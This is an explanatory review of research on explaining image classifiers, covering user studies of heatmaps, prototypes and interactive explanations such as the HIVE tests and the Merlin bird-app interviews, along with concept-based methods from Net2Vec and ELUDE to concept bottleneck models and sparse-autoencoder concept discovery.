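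The groups predicted the label correctly 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two was inconclusive, but the 70% and 55% groups clearly did worse than the group with correct highlights. So faithfulness matters to users, at least when they have no intuition to fall back on. Even with correct highlights, though, many people stayed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the feature the AI used.

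The same experiment shows that people's ratings of explanations can be unreliable. Participants' opinions of the explanations tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights, so people with a bad explanation couldn't tell that it was bad. In HIVE, people rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good" on average, both before and after the task, and the average dropped only when they saw their scores. A task with a right answer is a safer test than a rating, because an explanation can be rated highly for being plausible, but people who are misled by it will score worse on the task.

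*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) offers some hope that more faithful explanations will help with photographs too. It concerns classifiers that explain a decision through parts of the picture, such as a bird's wing. Their evidence for the wing often includes information from elsewhere in the picture, and the paper presents a classifier designed to prevent this. In a pilot study with 33 people, participants identified both the true species and the model's decision more often with its explanations than with those of two other part-based classifiers or a saliency method. However, the paper mentions a statistically significant difference from only one of these three methods.

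### How far the results carry

Other studies have found a similar weakness. In *EPIC* (2025), participants judged predictions using a newer kind of prototype explanation. On bird photographs, they recognised 61.1% of correct predictions as correct, but only 29.4% of wrong predictions as wrong.

Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Some found benefits, but many found no effect or even worse performance. The choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference, and the task mattered more. When people had to answer a question about the image, such as what it shows, heatmaps usually helped only if the AI was right, as in HIVE's distinction task. Heatmaps helped more often when the question was about the AI, such as what it would predict or whether it had a bias, and usually when the AI was wrong. Müller didn't screen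 the studies for quality, so this pattern is tentative, but it fits Fong's advice to use heatmaps for finding a model's failures.

The more serious limitation of HIVE is its artificial setting. Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would involve experts or the actual users of an application. A birdwatcher could use knowledge that was deliberately excluded from HIVE, and might notice that a heatmap doesn't highlight the one marking that distinguishes two species.

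Kim and colleagues think the time and skill needed to design such studies and build their web pages are bigger obstacles than money, and they published their code so that others could reuse it. Testing Grad-CAM on the distinction task cost $70, which paid 50 people $12 an hour for about seven minutes each, though experts would presumably cost more. Fong adds ethics approval and quality control to the obstacles. In both talks she asks researchers to "invest in and reward human evaluation studies", as they do with dataset development.

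### What the users of a bird app wanted

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), again with Fong, interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that uses AI to identify birds from photographs and sound recordings. Some participants knew almost nothing about birds and others worked with birds, and their knowledge of AI varied as widely. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they made mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three real identifications. One identification was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake that a person wouldn't make.

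All the participants wanted practical information, such as how confident the app was, when it tended to fail, or which part of a recording contained the bird. Only AI specialists and the most enthusiastic birders would have gone out of their way to learn how the system worked. One participant preferred not to know because they didn't want to "ruin the mystique."

Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to believe the app, which is the use that HIVE tests. Twice as many wanted to get better at identifying birds themselves. Some hoped to learn to take photographs the app could handle more easily, and a few AI specialists wanted to send its developers more detailed corrections.

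Prototypes were the most popular form, with 14 participants naming them as a favourite. They liked seeing a box around a wing or a bill next to a matching example, because birders teach each other in the same way. Most participants also liked concepts, but "white body" and "long beak" were too vague for people who talk about wingbars and rumps, and the weights confused some of them ("is 1.7 good?"). Example photographs were easy to understand but didn't show which features the app had used. Heatmaps divided people the most. Ten participants found them too coarse, often complaining that they just highlighted the bird. Another objection was that heatmaps don't explain why the highlighted areas matter ("Yes it's important, but why was it important?").

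Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between the people who create explanations and the people who use them. Participants who worked with AI found all four forms of explanation intuitive, and some asked for more numbers, while people with little AI background found the numbers overwhelming. Researchers who test explanations on their colleagues are likely to miss this, and Fong recommends designing explanations with users.

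The preferences are opinions, and they have the same weakness as other ratings. In HIVE, people did only moderately well with ProtoPNet and barely better than chance with ProtoTree. Their judgements of how similar two patches looked barely correlated (0.06) with ProtoTree's similarity scores. The Merlin interviews couldn't reveal a mismatch like this, because the researchers had designed the matches themselves. Two participants who knew about explainable AI asked whether real versions would be faithful. Another worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to someone trying to learn. The interviews are better evidence of what people want explanations for than of which form would serve them best.

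Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used the same interviews for a study of trust, *Humans, AI, and Context*. Most participants trusted Merlin in general but still checked individual identifications, for example by comparing their photograph with reference pictures or asking whether the species was common in the area. Some of those who knew little about birds couldn't do this. They would depend most on an explanation but be least able to spot a bad one. One said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect," and admitted to not knowing enough to notice a mistake.

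### Letting people interact with an explanation

A static picture can't respond to a follow-up question. Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether interactive features would help, with 24 participants who had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning. Each person tried 12 mock-ups, which presented heatmaps, concepts and prototypes in four versions:

- a static picture
- a slider that hid the less important parts of the explanation
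- an overlay that named or located parts of the bird when the user pointed at the explanation
- a set of menus for editing the bird, for example by changing a red wing to blue, which updated the explanation and the prediction

Participants preferred the overlay to the static picture and the editing menus, and they found it the easiest for connecting regions of the picture with parts of the bird. Twelve said the slider made explanations less overwhelming. None of the features significantly changed how well participants thought they understood the model.

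Editing comes closest to Fong's idea that anyone should be able to test an explanation by changing the picture. Twenty participants found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used it to clear up a misunderstanding of the static concept charts, which had confused 16 people. But editing also caused the most trouble, because six menus with two options each produce 64 possible birds, and one edit could change several things in the explanation at once. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, and 11 struggled to work out which edit had caused which change. In 61 of 72 trials, people coped by undoing each edit before trying another. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time, offering fewer options, and starting with a static view that people can understand without interacting with it.

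Participants all came from academic or research institutions and had only about two minutes to explore each mock-up. The study also relies on ratings and interviews, so it can't show whether interaction helps people catch a model's errors. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that interaction could worsen confirmation bias, because users might keep editing the picture until the explanation matches what they already believed.

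## Explaining a decision through named concepts

Fong's formula for "sheepdog" is 1.2 × fur + 0.7 × paw − 0.6 × tree, where each concept counts as 1 if it is present in the photograph and 0 if it isn't. A photograph with fur and a paw but no tree therefore scores 1.9. A heatmap only marks the places that mattered in one photograph, whereas the formula applies to every photograph the classifier is given. The formula also shows which concepts mattered and how much, including those that count against the class, such as trees.

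Fong had studied both heatmaps and concepts for years before her 2023 talk, although in it she presents this work as a move from heatmaps to concepts. Her first paper on concepts appeared in 2018, between her two main papers on heatmaps.

### How a network stores a concept

Each layer of a convolutional network contains many filters, which respond to patterns in the picture. Researchers had tried to name individual filters by looking at the pictures that produced their strongest responses. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested whether one filter is enough to represent a concept. They used Broden, a collection of over 60,000 pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to animals and rooms.

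Their method keeps only the strongest 0.5% of each filter's responses. It then learns a weight for every filter in the layer so that the weighted sum outlines the concept. The score is the area shared by this outline and a hand-drawn one, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For one photograph of a dog in Fong's 2020 tutorial, the best single filter scored 0.18, the top four together 0.63 and the whole layer 0.77.

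In the last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts. Most of the exceptions had few example pictures or were tiny objects, which made the weights hard to learn. Performance peaked at about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Filters were also used for several concepts. One responded about equally well to sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detected an animal's torso.

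These results cast doubt on naming a filter after the pictures it responds to most strongly. The best "dog" filter did not respond strongly to many pictures of dogs. Fong and Vedaldi therefore recommend showing examples from the whole range of results, including poor ones.

They also treated each concept's list of weights as a vector, so that concepts could be added and subtracted. Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" gave a vector whose nearest concept was "sky". The match was loose, though, with a similarity of only 0.17 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

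Net2Vec shows that information about dogs is present in a layer. It doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose a label.

### What the labels leave out

In *ELUDE* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tried to explain a network's final answer. They ran a scene-recognition network on ADE20k, a collection of photographs with labels for the objects in them, and fitted a formula like the sheepdog one to the network's answers, using only the presence or absence of 112 objects and parts.

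The formula matched the network's answer 95.7% of the time when the network only had to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. It needed only six concepts, with sky the strongest sign of an outdoor scene and floor the strongest sign of an indoor one. With 16 scene categories, agreement fell to 46.2%. In a 2022 talk, Fong reported 28.8% agreement for 365 categories.

The missing concepts account for only part of the shortfall. The network was trained on different photographs, which limits how well any formula fitted on ADE20k can match its answers. Even a formula that used the network's own internal features matched only 97.7% of the answers for two categories and 78.0% for 16. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar ceiling of 75.7% for 365 categories. Relative to these ceilings, the labels explain nearly everything with two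 categories, about three-fifths with 16 and under two-fifths with 365.

The 46.2% also averages very different results. The formula reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home/hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven other categories, perhaps because ADE20k has far more photographs of homes. A weighted sum also can't account for a sink meaning one thing next to a bed and another next to a stove. A more flexible rule might do better with the same labels, though it would be harder to read.

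ELUDE fills the gap with a few unnamed features from inside the network. Eight of them raised the agreement for 16 categories to over 75%. People can try to name a feature by looking at the photographs where it is strongest, and some features seemed to represent golf courses or castle-like buildings. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that having few unnamed features does not prove a model is interpretable enough, because those features can still be very important to its answers.

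### What a fractional score can hide

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, compute their answers from concept scores alone. These scores are usually fractional numbers, not 1s and 0s. On one of Fong's 2022 slides, fur scores 9.2, paw 3.5 and tree −6.5. The sheepdog score is then 11.04 + 2.45 + 3.90 = 17.39, so the absence of a tree adds more to it than the presence of a paw.

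Fong objects that such numbers are hard to interpret and "can encode hidden information". Suppose a model scores "red wing" at 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another. Both scores mean the wing is red, but the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. The explanation would then name the red wing as the reason for a decision that depended on something else.

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds from 112 attributes. They replaced its fractional scores with the true labels and fitted a new formula, which reproduced only 29.4% of the model's answers, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary network trained without concepts. If the model's scores had represented only what their names describe, the true labels should have reproduced a much larger share of its answers than of the ordinary network's.

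Faulty labels may account for part of this. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports mistakes and widespread ambiguity in the bird labels that most of this research uses. But the paper also presents a way to alter a picture that changes a model's final answer without changing its concept predictions. This is a more direct sign of hidden information, because it would be impossible if the answer depended only on which concepts the model considered present.

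### The choice of labelled photographs

To fit a formula or name a filter, researchers need a probe dataset, a set of images labelled with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene network twice, first with ADE20k and then with photographs from PASCAL VOC. The explanation for "hockey arena" consisted of grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but of plaything and road with PASCAL.

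They also used an existing method to name individual neurons (here the same as filters). Of the 123 neurons that received a name from both datasets, 69 received very different ones. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using PASCAL.

Net2Vec suggests a harmless explanation, which is that a filter can respond to several concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both concepts. However, they counted an overlap of just 0.04 as strong, and the pool-table neuron scored only 0.069 for pool tables, so many of these names were poor descriptions to begin with.

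Combining neurons didn't solve the problem. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers learned one weighted combination of neurons from each dataset, much as in Net2Vec. Both combinations usually recognised the concept well, but the average similarity between them was only about 0.08.

The two sets of photographs differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of PASCAL images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and "dog" appears in the PASCAL explanation for cornfields. PASCAL's bedroom photographs tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. *CoProNN* (2024) found the same sensitivity in a study of animal classes. Its "striped" examples came from tigers and fish, but its "dotted" examples came from clothing, materials and drawing software, so they represented spots on an animal poorly.

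Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images. They admit this is difficult because very few large datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If a network recognises bedrooms by first finding a bed, it should be able to recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training simple classifiers to detect each concept from a network's internal features. They scored the classifiers with a measure that adjusts for how rare each concept is, and a higher score means the concept is easier to learn.

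The median score was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they help to explain. The gap was wider for birds, at 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. The researchers also compared ten random scenes with the five most important concepts in an explanation of each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five concepts were harder, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "screen door" (9.6%).

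Fong's example of "bed" and "bedroom" is an illustration, not a finding. The paper's own explanation of a bedroom uses 37 concepts, and "bed" is one of the few that the researchers don't mark as harder than the class.

Fong concludes in her slides that this "suggests that explanations are not causal", meaning that the network doesn't reach its answer through the named concepts. The paper calls learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. Calling it necessary is too strong, because weak evidence can add up. Suppose a network has five independent concept detectors that are each right 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 84% of the time, so the class is easier to recognise than any of the concepts, even though the network reached its answer only through them.

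This could easily be true of toilets and bathrooms. It is less likely to be true of "sculpture", which scored 0.7% in the explanation of an art gallery that scored 27.4%. The low scores are therefore a good reason to doubt particular concepts, but they don't show that the explanations as a whole are non-causal.

A better reason for doubt is that these methods detect only correlations. Testing for a cause would require removing the bed from the picture and seeing whether the answer changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose doing this with generated images. They note that methods like Fong's 2019 masks come closer to capturing causes, but explain only one photograph at a time.

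### How many concepts people can use

Some existing methods used all 1,197 Broden concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online to find out how many concepts people can manage. Each participant ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface used the ticks to compute a score for each of four possible scenes. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead.

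| Explanation | Median seconds per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 | not applicable | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer overall and missed more of what was in the picture. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. But their predictions of the model's answer hardly got worse, perhaps because missing a few concepts seldom changes which scene scores highest.

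In a second task, participants saw how often explanations of different sizes matched the model and chose the one they preferred. Only 6% chose the largest, with 64 concepts, and the rest chose 32 or fewer. The paper calls 32 an "upper bound", but this limit comes mainly from people's preferences. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

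The comparison with example photographs raises more doubt about concept-based explanations. The researchers used only pictures for which the formula gave the model's actual answer, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have predicted that answer every time. Despite this advantage, concepts helped people predict the answer barely better than examples did, and examples took less time.

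### Faithfulness against understandability

Shorter lists and yes-or-no concepts are easier to read but may describe the model less accurately. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turned this into a choice that the user can make. Their explanation has two steps, one from the network's internal features to concept scores and another from those scores to an answer. The computer chooses both steps to minimise

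λ₁ × (mismatch with the network's output) + λ₂ × (mismatch with the concept labels).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each mismatch. The user also chooses what counts as a match. Suppose the network gives "bedroom" 60% and "studio" 40%. An explanation that gives them 90% and 10% reproduces the answer but not the scores, so under UFO it is less faithful than one that reproduces both. The concepts can be yes-or-no values (the easiest to understand), probabilities such as 0.74 for "bed", or numbers of any size.

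Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the distance between the explanation's scores and the network's, where lower is better. Among explanations fitted to the full scores, those with unrestricted numbers came closest. For indoor and outdoor scenes, their distance was 0.93, while explanations with yes-or-no concepts had a distance of 4.20. With 16 categories, the distances were 1.26 and 2.95, respectively.

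The researchers conclude that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful. Their results mostly support this, with exceptions. Probabilities should be less understandable but more faithful than yes-or-no values, yet they did worse for indoor and outdoor scenes (6.79 against 4.20). Among explanations fitted only to the network's answer, unrestricted numbers did worst on the same task, at 15.08 against 7.13 for yes-or-no concepts. UFO also assumes that yes-or-no concepts are easier to understand, without testing this on people.

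The problem of hidden information affects UFO too. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that fractional concept scores may contain other information, possibly including unlabelled concepts. If so, an explanation may measure as more faithful to the network partly because its "bed" score reflects more than beds. Its account of the decision would then be less accurate.

The settings also changed which concepts appeared. With yes-or-no values, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match the full scores, and cap, buffet and saucepan when it only had to match the answer. Across all the settings, two explanations of the same scene typically shared only one or two of their top ten concepts. Some of this disagreement is an artefact, because the researchers removed overlapping concepts separately for each kind of value and so began with different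 lists. But both yes-or-no versions used the same list, so this can't explain the different results for "bedroom".

Explanations can disagree like this even when they all fit well. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) constructs a dataset with 15 possible concepts, in which seven different combinations all classify the data accurately, so a good fit can't show which of the seven a model uses.

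### Letting the network supply the concepts

In her 2023 talk, Fong asked researchers to be realistic about these limitations and also to work on them. Much of the work since then has replaced the hand-made list of concepts with concepts found inside the network.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. *ConceptScope* (2025) collects the images that activate each feature most strongly and uses GPT-4o to write a short description of what they have in common. The method can also mark roughly where the concept appears in a picture, somewhat like a heatmap.

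This is a good answer to the objection that labelled concepts leave too much out. With ELUDE, people had to look at photographs to describe the remainder, a step the newer methods automate. *Position* (2025), which reviews results with sparse autoencoders, argues that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Sparse autoencoders also reduce the learnability problem. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that a network may struggle to distinguish the concepts on a list written without reference to it, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from what the network already represents.

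Naming features still depends on a probe dataset, though less so because nobody has to label the photographs. A feature that responds to horses will get a misleading name if the dataset contains no horses.

Automatic naming can also introduce a new kind of error, a name that is too specific. In *AnyBottle* (2026), most of the discovered concepts were easy to recognise and consistent across ten images. But one feature got the name "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" although several of its images probably showed a chainsaw handle. The feature consistently picked out a mechanical part with a handle. An auditor who read only the name would get a plausible but false account of what the network had detected.

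Explanations built from discovered concepts can still be long. *AnyBottle* adds concepts in rounds until accuracy stops improving. Easy images needed only a handful of concepts, but harder images needed many more, and one medical dataset took 314 rounds.

The new methods do little about hidden information, because a discovered feature's strength is still a fractional number. A set of images that strongly activate a feature also doesn't show that the feature caused the answer. To test that, researchers would still have to change the feature or the picture and observe the result.

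*Concepts from Representations* also uses a language model to discard concepts that look like shortcuts, such as descriptions of the background. This makes sense when building a new classifier that has to rely on the remaining concepts. But in an audit of an existing classifier, this filter could discard the concept of snow behind the wolf, which is what the auditor needs to know about.
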